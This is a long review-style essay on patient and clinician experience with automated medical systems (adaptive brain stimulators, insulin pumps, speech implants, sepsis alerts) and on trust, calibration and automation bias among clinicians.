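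People deciding whether a patient should have an adaptive stimulator talked mostly about symptoms, quality of life and practical matters rather than autonomy. For *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 trial patients, 20 caregivers and 10 people who had declined to take part. Of the 41 patients and caregivers, 27 mentioned hopes of relief from symptoms and 20 mentioned a poor or declining quality of life. One caregiver hoped that the patient would "gain some of that control back in her life". The people who declined mainly gave practical reasons, although some did not want to be among the first to try the technology. If fear of being controlled by a machine were widespread, they would probably have mentioned it. But the interviewers asked why people had enrolled or declined, not what they thought about autonomy,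 and patients can worry about autonomy without basing their decision on it.

The best figures on how patients' desire for control changes come from conventional deep brain stimulation, which the patient can only switch on or off. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease, recruited from consecutive surgical patients rather than self-selected volunteers. Before surgery and three and six months after it, the patients rated from 0 to 10 how much control they wanted over the stimulator's settings and how much they had over their lives.

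Merner and colleagues expected both ratings to rise. In fact, the patients felt more in control of their lives but wanted less control of the stimulator. The interviews, which the researchers analysed for 39 of the patients, show a similar shift:

| Patients who gave reasons for wanting | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the settings | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
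| Control shared with the clinical team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| No control beyond the on/off switch | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because many patients gave reasons on more than one side. Those who wanted no control often said they trusted the team or were afraid of harming themselves.

The two changes were only weakly correlated (−0.31), with one accounting for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Neither tracked the improvement in patients' movement as scored by clinicians, although patients often attributed the changes to relief of their symptoms. Patients' idea of "control" also shifted during the study. Several who said before surgery that an on/off switch amounted to no control felt by the end that it gave them primary control. They may have learnt what they needed, or adjusted their wishes to what was on offer.

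These findings don't transfer easily to adaptive stimulators. The patients in Merner and colleagues' study left the settings to clinicians they knew, who asked them how they felt. With an adaptive device, an algorithm does part of that work, and it responds to a brain signal whether or not that signal matches how the patient feels.

### Living with adaptive stimulation

Evidence from people who use adaptive stimulation at home is recent and limited. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), eight patients spent two weeks on continuous stimulation and two weeks on adaptive stimulation, and rated their symptoms at home. As a group, they reported significantly better well-being on adaptive stimulation, and six of the eight chose to stay on it. Only three improved significantly when the researchers analysed each patient separately. All eight knew which mode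 they were on, so their hopes for the new technology may have raised their ratings.

Patients' choices seem to depend on how well the device treats their symptoms. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* (2025), which develops an algorithm for stimulators that could tune themselves, mentions four patients who tried both adaptive and conventional stimulation. Three preferred the adaptive mode, but the fourth went back to conventional stimulation because tremor returned when the device lowered the current towards its minimum. The man whose current varied between 0.8 and 1.2 milliamperes was satisfied overall but still had trouble walking.

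*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2026), a review, cites a pooled analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 participants, in which adaptive stimulation improved movement symptoms by about 34%. Even the first large trial in patients' homes followed only 40 people for about ten months. Nobody yet knows how patients feel about such a device after ten years, when their disease has progressed and they may no longer remember what they were like without it.

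### Living with an automated insulin pump

Far more is known about insulin pumps, and most of the findings are favourable. Lawton, Kyle and colleagues interviewed 22 adults who had used an automated system for six to twelve months and found wide-ranging benefits for their health and quality of life (*What training and support do people need*, 2025). In *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* (2025), 82% of the young people were happy to have the system control their glucose automatically, and 95% would recommend it. They liked not having to count carbohydrates or enter doses for meals.

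The same adolescents scored slightly lower for diabetes distress and fear of low blood sugar with the pump than with their usual care, but the differences were not significant. Their expectations had averaged 81 out of 100, and their experience averaged 70. Just over a quarter complained that the algorithm responded poorly, particularly when their glucose was high, and some found the alarms disruptive. Evidently, patients can be happy with a machine's control while finding fault with it and still worrying about their illness.

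In *Exploring the Use of Hybrid Closed-Loop Systems* (2026), a study of a pilot in the English health service, 14 users and 12 partners described building up trust in the pumps through trial and error. They had technical difficulties, but previous experience of diabetes technology helped. According to *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026), experienced users can lose trust again after a sensor error, a failed infusion, an unexplained swing in their glucose, or a decision by the algorithm that conflicts with what they expected.

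*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (Altnickel, 2026) describes such a failure in detail, in a ten-year-old child who wore a hybrid system for 14 days. Pressure on the sensor caused inaccurate readings, and the pump responded by suspending insulin. The child's glucose then rose too high, and someone had to correct it by hand 18 times. Caregivers had to intervene on 85.7% of the nights, and the repeated alarms wore them down. This is a single case, chosen because it went badly, and the child's glucose was more stable overall. It does show how automation can change a family's work instead of removing it. The caregivers no longer had to make every dosing decision, but they had to stay ready to notice errors in the system's decisions.

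The algorithm in this case worked as intended but acted on a false reading. Adaptive stimulators can fail in the same way. In the study of eight patients, electrical artefacts, signals that do not come from the brain activity of interest, led some devices to adapt wrongly. A parent who doubts a glucose sensor can check it with a finger-prick blood test, but a patient with a stimulator has no comparable home test for beta activity. If her symptoms get worse, the cause may be the disease, her medication or the device.

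### Hearing and seeing what the software selects

Some implants use predictions to choose what their users perceive. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues held four focus groups with 19 developers. Six worked on cochlear implants for deaf people, eight on visual implants for blind people, and five on speech implants for people who are paralysed and can't speak. The developers wanted these devices to make people more independent, but some thought that predictive algorithms could reduce users' control.

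A cochlear implant user at a concert may want to listen to the music or to the friend beside her. Noise-suppressing software hinders her if it filters out the one she wants to hear. It can also put her in danger by suppressing the sound of an approaching car. One developer preferred to let users switch between sounds themselves, as hearing people do with their attention. Others expected preferences to differ, partly because users are accustomed to the varying degrees of control their present hearing aids give them.

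The visual implant turns camera images into points of light that the user perceives, and AI selects what is important in the scene. One developer pointed out that a user would find it hard to learn what the AI leaves out. A simple program that only traces the edges of objects shows less, but its user can learn its limits and allow for them. For someone crossing a road, a cruder picture with known gaps may be safer than a better one with unpredictable gaps. Giving the user a switch would not solve this problem, because the user would not know when to use it.

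### A sentence the user did not mean

A speech implant picks up brain activity while its user tries to speak, and software turns it into text or a synthetic voice. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) explain the steps in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*. One program detects that the user is trying to speak, and in one system it caught 98% of attempts to say a word. A decoder then estimates which sounds or words the brain activity represents. These estimates are often wrong, so a language model adjusts the result towards a likely sentence, based on which words tend to follow others in large collections of text.

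Suppose a man with advanced motor neuron disease tries to tell his doctor, "I don't want my sister to decide." The decoder recognises the first six words, but the signal for the last one is weak. People far more often say they don't want a relative to worry, so the language model chooses "worry", and the device speaks the sentence aloud. The doctor hears a kind remark about the sister and misses the patient's instruction that she should not decide on his treatment.

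*Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) offers two distinctions for analysing such a case. The first is between technical accuracy, which means that each step of the system correctly represents the previous one, and semantic accuracy, which means that the sentence matches what the user wanted to say. Technical accuracy does not guarantee semantic accuracy, because the language model adds something that was not in the brain signal. The second distinction is between responsibility and ownership. The man helped to cause the sentence by trying to speak, but on this account he does not own it, because he does not endorse its content as his own.

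One objection is that ordinary speakers often don't know their exact words in advance either. Maslen and Rainey accept this and call intentions to speak without exact words in mind "hazy". If the man had only wanted to say something considerate about his sister, with no particular word in mind, "worry" might have expressed it as well as any word of his own. A predicted word is therefore not foreign to the user just because a machine supplied it. But he did have a word in mind, and the model replaced it with one that changed the meaning.

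Sankaran and colleagues give a different reply, that current decoders make many more mistakes without a language model, so the model usually brings the output closer to what the user intended. They compare this with autocorrect and accept that a trade-off between speed and control would arise with autocomplete, where the model writes ahead of the user. This is a good argument for having a language model, but it is about averages. When a decoder works alone, its errors tend to be obvious, and the doctor would ask the man to repeat himself. With a language model, an error is more likely to be a fluent sentence that nobody thinks to question. The developers in the focus groups raised a related concern, that biases in the model could affect what the user appears to say.

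The remedy depends on which kind of control the user lacks. *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control* (2024), an editorial, distinguishes executory control (over whether and when speech comes out) from guidance control (over how it is formulated). A veto would give the man executory control, so he could have stopped the sentence about worrying, but he would still have had no way to say "decide". For that he needs guidance control. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (2024) argues that a predictive model always limits guidance control to some extent, because it helps shape the output.

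Sankaran and colleagues propose ways to balance speed and accuracy. The system could show likely alternatives or let the user spell a doubtful word. The user could also confirm or reject a sentence with a signal that the implant detects very reliably, such as an attempted hand movement. These checks take time, and if the voice speaks while the user is still trying to form the words, the user can correct a mistake only after the listener has heard it. Sankaran and colleagues would therefore let users choose between speed and accuracy according to the situation, with more checking for matters such as legal testimony.

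Maslen and Rainey would also give up some efficiency for control. They argue that someone who moves a robotic arm with a brain implant cares mainly about reaching the goal, whereas for a speaker the choice of words along the way matters more. This seems right for anything a listener might act on. Until the man has had a real chance to reject the sentence, the doctor should treat it as the device's prediction of what he meant. Once he approves it, the sentence becomes his, although his approval means less if he is exhausted and needs a minute to correct a single word.

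### Control that the illness had already taken

Critics say that devices that act before the patient does take decisions away from her. An obvious reply is that these devices give the patient back more control than they take, because she had already lost that control to her illness. A person with a hand tremor does not choose to shake, and someone who cannot speak has no control over her wording that a language model could reduce.

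Much of the evidence supports the reply, at least for movement disorders and diabetes. Four of the six people with the seizure-warning implant felt more confident or in control, and Merner and colleagues' patients felt more in control of their lives while wanting less control of the stimulator. *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* (2025) collects accounts from a group of 383 users of open-source insulin systems, which people with diabetes assemble themselves from software and compatible pumps. The users describe struggling with costs, insurers and pumps that would not work with the software. People who go to such lengths to let an algorithm handle their dosing are exercising their autonomy, though they are not typical patients.

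But the reply compares life with the device to life with the untreated illness, and that is often the wrong comparison. A patient who could have a conventional stimulator, or an adaptive one that she can override, needs to know what she would gain and lose with the silent version. Relief from a tremor does not by itself justify a design that leaves her unable to find out what the device has done.

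The reply also depends on the patient experiencing her illness as a loss of control. Patient 3 didn't, or had found a way not to, and the device itself made her feel powerless. The reply is weakest for mood. When a pump lowers a child's glucose, everyone can agree what the illness is and what the treatment should achieve. But the patient at the wedding is simply happy, and a stimulator that lowers her mood takes away happiness that her illness had left her.

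## Trust in a system that speaks or acts unasked

The patients in Merner and colleagues' study who wanted no control over their stimulators often said they trusted the clinical team. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust the device itself. The answer affects whom a clinician or patient can hold to account when a system acts unasked and makes a mistake. In this section, "the user" means a clinician who receives alerts or advice, except in passages about patients.

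### The case against trusting a machine

The argument that nobody can trust a machine has four steps:

1. Trusting someone takes more than predicting what they will do.
2. It also takes a belief that they mean well, or that they have an obligation and can answer for it.
3. An AI system means nobody well and cannot answer for anything.
4. People can therefore rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

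*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) supports the first step with the example of a burglar who has noticed that a homeowner goes out at nine every Monday. He relies on her to do it again, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. When a man in chronic pain returns to the doctor who has supported him for 15 years, he does trust her. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If he stopped treating them well, they would be disappointed but not betrayed, because they had never trusted him. Similarly, people are annoyed by a lift that is out of order but don't feel betrayed by it.

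Philosophers differ over what trust requires beyond prediction. Some say the trusted person must have goodwill, so that she is moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Others say she must have an obligation, so that she deserves blame if she fails. Ryan and Hatherley argue that AI meets neither condition. If a system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Ryan adds that calling AI trustworthy is harmful because it draws attention away from the people responsible. He objects in particular to a European Commission expert group's view that the technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as its makers.

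### Trusting people through a machine

Nickel (2022) argues in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* that people can trust AI without assuming that it has goodwill or obligations, because the obligations can belong to those who design and install it. On his account, a clinician trusts a system when she is willing to let it settle certain questions for her, since she expects that it will do this well and that it should. What it should do depends on its purpose. A tool for predicting which patients will return to hospital should predict this reasonably well, and its makers owe it to the clinician to ensure that it does, because they invited her to hand over part of her judgement.

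She has probably never met these people. Nickel replies that someone in quarantine may come to trust whoever delivers their parcels, without knowing whether it is one person or several.

Ryan could accept most of this. He agrees that people can trust a company, and a lift manufacturer has duties to passengers whether or not anyone trusts the lift. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "trust". The review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025) describes one proposal to speak instead of "confidence", the belief that what has happened before will happen again. But Nickel's definition has a practical advantage, because it makes people ask exactly what the clinician has handed over. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of eighteen experts settled on a similar definition, in which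 trust means giving a system discretionary power over a specific task.

Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, adopt the view that trusting an algorithm means relying on it while checking it less. They think clinicians can properly trust the developer, the regulator and the hospital, all of whom can answer for their work, but should rely on the output for a particular patient only as far as they have grounds to think it right. For example, a regulator's approval is a reason to trust the people behind a system, but it does not establish that a particular alert is correct.

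This warning is useful but hard to follow with a system that monitors every patient all day. A doctor can check an alert by examining the patient, but she cannot examine each of the hundreds of patients for whom the system has raised no alert. Such a tool is meant to let doctors check less, so the hospital has to establish how much less is safe.

### What the dispute means for clinicians and patients

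To judge whether a clinician's trust in a system is sound, Nickel proposes asking which question the clinician lets the system settle, whether there are good reasons to let it, whether the clinician knows those reasons, and whether the system's authority has proper limits. A sepsis alert is meant to settle which patients someone should look at now. A nurse who gets used to it may start to let it settle which patients she doesn't need to look at, and a system can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

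When a system offers advice unasked, it is also less clear who gave it authority. The hospital switched on the alert, and its protocol may require the nurse to respond. Nickel says that someone who gives a system authority only because she has no other good option does not trust it. If a nurse follows a wrong alert for that reason alone, the hospital that chose the alert and wrote the protocol is more responsible than she is.

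Hatherley is mainly concerned about patients. He argues that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, they will have a duty to defer to it, and patients will end up depending on something that cannot care about them. But a system that is more accurate on average may lack a fact that matters for one patient. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, give the example of an algorithm that finds a patient fit to go home although he cannot walk well even on level ground. The algorithm has no information about the stairs at the entrance to his building or the stairs up to his bedroom. He still needs to trust his doctor to ask about his home.

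Patients' trust in AI may depend on their trust in people. The prostate cancer patients in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025) based theirs on good past care and on accountable professionals. One mentioned a hernia operation, a knee replacement and treatment for his shoulder. These are good reasons to trust a hospital, but they are not evidence that its software can recognise cancer. A patient who reasons this way relies on clinicians to have judged the software properly.

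### Trust that matches reliability

Engineers who study automation have mostly been more concerned with whether people trust it the right amount than with whether "trust" is the right word. In a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See described trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust is likely to lead people to over-rely on the system, and too little is likely to lead them to under-rely on it.

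A doctor's trust can match a system's accuracy on average without helping her tell correct alerts from false ones. Suppose that a quarter of a hospital's alerts are correct and that a doctor, knowing this, acts on every fourth alert. Out of 100 alerts, she will act on only about six of the 25 correct ones and on about 19 false ones. A colleague who also acts on 25 alerts, but chooses them by looking at the patients, could do far better. If a researcher asked how often they follow the alerts, both would give the same answer.

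Trust in an alert system has two parts, the user's readiness to act when there is an alarm and her readiness to relax when there is none, and each needs separate calibration. False alarms reduce the readiness to act, because a doctor who has hurried to several patients and found nothing wrong will be slower to go to the next one. This is known as alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. A doctor who finds a very ill patient about whom the system gave no warning will start checking the others again, so misses reduce the readiness to relax.

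False alarms are easier to notice than misses, because every false alarm interrupts someone, while a miss is discovered only if somebody examines the patient or the patient gets visibly worse. A user who becomes too relaxed about checking patients is therefore also less likely to discover the misses that would show her she should check more.

Starke and colleagues describe a program for chest X-rays that writes the report itself if it considers an image normal and sends all other images to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, its sensitivity was 99.8% but its specificity was only 36.4%. It sent nearly two thirds of the normal images to a radiologist, but it almost never passed an abnormal image as normal. The program is useful because it spares radiologists the images it reports itself, but a radiologist who sees the many false alarms could wrongly conclude that it is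 useless. The false alarms add little work, because without the program she would have had to read those images anyway.

False alarms are a bigger problem in intensive care, because staff already have to respond to many machines. Starke and colleagues suggest that a better predictor could reduce alarm fatigue there. They cite a system that warns of circulatory failure up to eight hours ahead. It predicted 90% of the cases in its test data, 82% of them more than two hours in advance. These figures don't show whether it reduces alarm fatigue, which depends on how many false alarms it adds and how many older alarms the hospital can switch off because of it.

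### Sepsis alerts

Every 15 minutes, Epic's sepsis model gives adults in the emergency department and on the wards a score from 0 to 100, based on data that include their age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medication and nursing assessments. When the score passes a threshold, staff receive an alert. A score of 60 does not mean that the patient has a 60% risk of sepsis.

The first version, from 2018, had a poor record. Researchers often judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the illness gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. When researchers at a large academic hospital tested the first version on their own patients, its AUROC was 0.63, and it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while still raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, according to *From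 Algorithm to Bedside* (2026). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUROC ranged across several such tests from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model may partly have been detecting their suspicion.

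Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these numbers in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the systems, they set the threshold at each one so that the model flagged 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

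| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median warning before clinicians responded | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

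The second version did better than the first at all four, where the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's AUROC also roughly matched or exceeded the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) had found that Epic's earlier models performed worse in practice than the company had reported.

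Even so, about three quarters or more of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but four in five patients flagged there did not develop sepsis, because the condition was rarer there. The thresholds also differed widely between hospitals, so a doctor who moved from Michigan to Emory and kept her old sense of what counts as a high score would worry unnecessarily about many patients.

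The figures are worse for a nurse who wants to know whether a patient with a high score will have sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues found that this happened after only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold. Many of these were repeat scores for the same patient, so a hospital can reduce the burden of alerts by silencing further ones for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues modelled the effect of silencing them for eight hours.

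The absence of an alert is more reassuring, since 97% to 99% of the patients whom the model did not flag did not develop sepsis. But the researchers had set the thresholds so that the model flagged 60% of the patients who did develop sepsis and missed the other 40%. They also excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores that early. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are included, the model gave advance warning of only about 42% of the cases there. A nurse might look after unflagged patients for weeks without seeing the model miss a case, and conclude that she can safely rely on it to watch for sepsis.

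A hospital can reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 patient visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. At one low threshold, the model found 82% of the sepsis cases, but only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A lower threshold can therefore make staff less willing to act on an alert, while a higher one gives them less reason to relax when there is no alert.

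Dutta and colleagues also found that whether an alert is false depends on how sepsis is defined. Under the definition they had used to train the model, 5,832 patients had sepsis, but only 2,366 did under the definition on which US hospitals base their quality reporting. A doctor who dismisses an alert as false may be using a different definition from the model's.

It is less clear how much the alerts add to what clinicians already suspect. When Dutta and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they used orders for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop when they counted all three kinds of order as signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis. The model probably gives some early warning, but the warning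 times in the table apply only to patients it correctly flagged.

Neither study shows whether the alerts help patients. Wong and colleagues measured how accurate the predictions were, not how staff responded or how many patients survived. At Mass General Brigham, staff did not see the scores. Accurate alerts don't help patients if staff ignore them, so hospitals need to record what happens after an alert as well as whether it was right.

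The results also show why doctors' trust in an alert has to be calibrated to the patient. Among emergency patients whom triage staff at Mass General Brigham rated most urgent, the AUROC was only 0.74, compared with 0.95 in a much less urgent group. Yet an alert was far more likely to be correct for the most urgent patients, because 18% of them had sepsis, compared with 0.1% of the less urgent group. A doctor should therefore take an alert more seriously for the most urgent patients, even though the model is worse at distinguishing which of them have sepsis.

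### What people say about trust and what they do

Researchers often measure trust by asking people about it, but the answers are a poor guide to behaviour. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 trial in which AI improved clinicians' accuracy overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were linked to its misleading influence. All the clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them. They may have been sincere, since people often do not notice what influences them.

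Another difficulty is that survey respondents consider a system in general, whereas a clinician has to decide about one patient, perhaps at the end of a long shift and under a protocol that leaves her little choice. Starke and colleagues cite research in which trust significantly affected people's intention to use AI. This may matter for a tool that a doctor opens when she wants advice, but it matters less for an alert the hospital has switched on for everyone.

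Researchers also mean different things by trust. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (2026) reviewed 33 papers. Of these, 19 discussed trust, and some called it necessary for adopting AI, but none explicitly defined it. If one questionnaire measures whether clinicians think a system is accurate and another measures whether they feel comfortable with it, the results are not comparable.

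Giving advice unasked may also change how much doctors trust a system. Hanhart and Zohar point out that doctors usually consult a colleague when they are in doubt, while an algorithm gives its opinion on every case. *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* (Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, 2025) reviews research which found that confident people seek less advice and give less weight to the advice they get. Unasked advice therefore also reaches doctors who feel sure of themselves and are likely to discount it, sometimes wrongly. This is an inference, partly from studies of human advisers. To test it directly, researchers could give clinicians the same advice unasked and on request, then compare what the clinicians say about the system and how often they follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

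It is easy to raise trust in a medical AI without improving the system. This matters if low trust is treated as a central barrier to adoption, as Starke and colleagues treat it at the start of their paper, because raising trust then looks like the remedy. Nickel quotes an article for software managers that advises presenting an AI as a humanoid or a "loyal pet" to help people trust it at first. This might work, but it would not help anyone tell a good alert from a bad one.

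Trust in a bad system does harm. Starke and colleagues describe software that selected patients for extra care in the United States. It measured need by the cost of a patient's past care, so it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. The more a clinic trusted the software, the more Black patients would have missed out on extra care. The experts therefore agreed that people should promote only warranted trust, meaning trust that has good grounds.

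Whether hospital staff should trust sepsis alerts more or less depends on how they use them. A doctor at Emory who ignores every alert should probably trust them more, because one in four flagged patients will develop sepsis. But the system also misses many cases, so a nurse on the same ward who stops watching patients without an alert should trust it less. A campaign to raise trust might help the doctor but would make the nurse's mistake worse. It would be more useful to tell each ward's staff how many of its recent alerts were correct and how many of its sepsis patients had no alert.

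## Over-reliance: when clinicians follow wrong suggestions

One common reason for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers test for it by planting errors in a system's advice and recording how clinicians respond. But clinicians also reject correct advice, which can do as much harm. In this section, "the user" means a clinician.

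### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, she misses something because the system did not flag it.

Programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, can cause errors of both commission and omission. A doctor commits an error of commission if the program wrongly reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, and she prescribes a blood thinner. She commits an error of omission if the program misses a real case and she therefore doesn't examine the ECG. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of ECG programs in which clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received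 unnecessary drugs as a result.

To detect automation bias, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make when they see the advice with those they would have made without it, because a doctor can follow wrong advice without showing the bias. She may have studied the evidence carefully and made the same mistake as the software because the case was misleading. Following wrong advice is not necessarily unreasonable either, since anyone who relies on a very accurate system will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

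Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed how often it occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed research on verification complexity, which is how hard it is to check a system's output. Both reviews predate the language models that now write diagnoses in fluent prose. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers it plausible that fluent wording makes the bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

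### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

The simplest explanation for over-reliance is that accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out. If so, people should defer more when answers are harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they do. A radiologist can check a mark on an X-ray by looking at the marked spot, but checking a written diagnosis, as Sánchez points out, takes much the same reasoning as making one.

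Another explanation is divided attention. A busy clinician may look less carefully at whatever a machine is already monitoring. Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can draw boxes around polyps, which are small growths on the bowel wall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when the software was on. They may have searched less thoroughly, or they may just have searched more efficiently.

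Clinicians may also defer to a system because they think its judgement is better than theirs. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some residents who changed the BI-RADS grade, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks, said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is a good reason to change it. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

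Finally, a clinician may feel less responsible for a decision she shares with a system. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a breast imaging simulation in which residents saw risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they graded the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. They graded the image wrongly but chose the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. The paper describes the first pattern as delegation, but caution could also explain part of it. A resident who sees a high risk estimate may order a biopsy she thinks unnecessary, because missing a cancer would be worse.

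These explanations are compatible, and most experiments cannot separate them, because they record only whether the clinician went wrong.

### A trial with planted errors

The best-known test of over-reliance on a language model took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues, describes the trial, which NEJM AI published in 2026. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

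The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unaltered and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They planned to insert subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify, according to the trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. The physicians could ignore ChatGPT and use conventional reference sources instead. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

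Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. Most items earned one point, but the best final diagnosis earned 18, so the overall score depended heavily on whether the participant reached the right diagnosis.

| | Unaltered advice | Planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
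|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The unadjusted gaps are smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points. But the averages probably understate the effect of an error. If they cover all six cases, as the registration suggests, and the physicians did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. Some physicians also never consulted ChatGPT, so its errors could not have misled them.

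The trial shows that these physicians could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez notes, it cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It was also small, and the physicians worked on written cases, with no patient to question or re-examine. The registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the preprint.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

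Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the 14-point drop may be an effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A physician may also adopt a convincing but mistaken diagnosis from a colleague's referral letter. Calling the effect automation bias requires showing that it is at least partly due to the advice coming from a machine. Qazi and colleagues gave everyone advice from ChatGPT, so they could not test this.

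A control group could show how much of the drop in scores was due to automation. This group would receive identical wrong recommendations but believe that a human specialist had written them. If its scores fell just as far, the trial would have measured how people respond to misinformation. If they fell less, the difference would be the part due to automation.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment of this type in *Do as AI say*. They gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, and, according to Sánchez, it reduced diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. This supports the objection, although the advice did not come from a chatbot that physicians could choose to consult. The label may still matter in other ways. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*,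 physicians rated the same kind of advice as better when it came from an AI, but all of it was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have followed an AI's mistakes more readily.

Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with good advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from the errors with the loss of help that the other group received. Separating the two would require a group without any advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 75%, most of the gap is lost help, whereas if they would have scored 84%, nearly all of it is harm. Other research suggests that at least some of it is harm. *Cognitive reshaping* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below what they achieved on their own.

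Whether a doctor would have believed the same wrong suggestion from a colleague matters for choosing a remedy, though it makes no difference to the patient. If any convincing error misleads doctors, warning them about AI in particular will achieve little, and it would be better to make advice easier to check. Software can also spread a mistake much more widely than a colleague can, by repeating it to every doctor who uses it.

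### Mammograms, microscope slides and lungs

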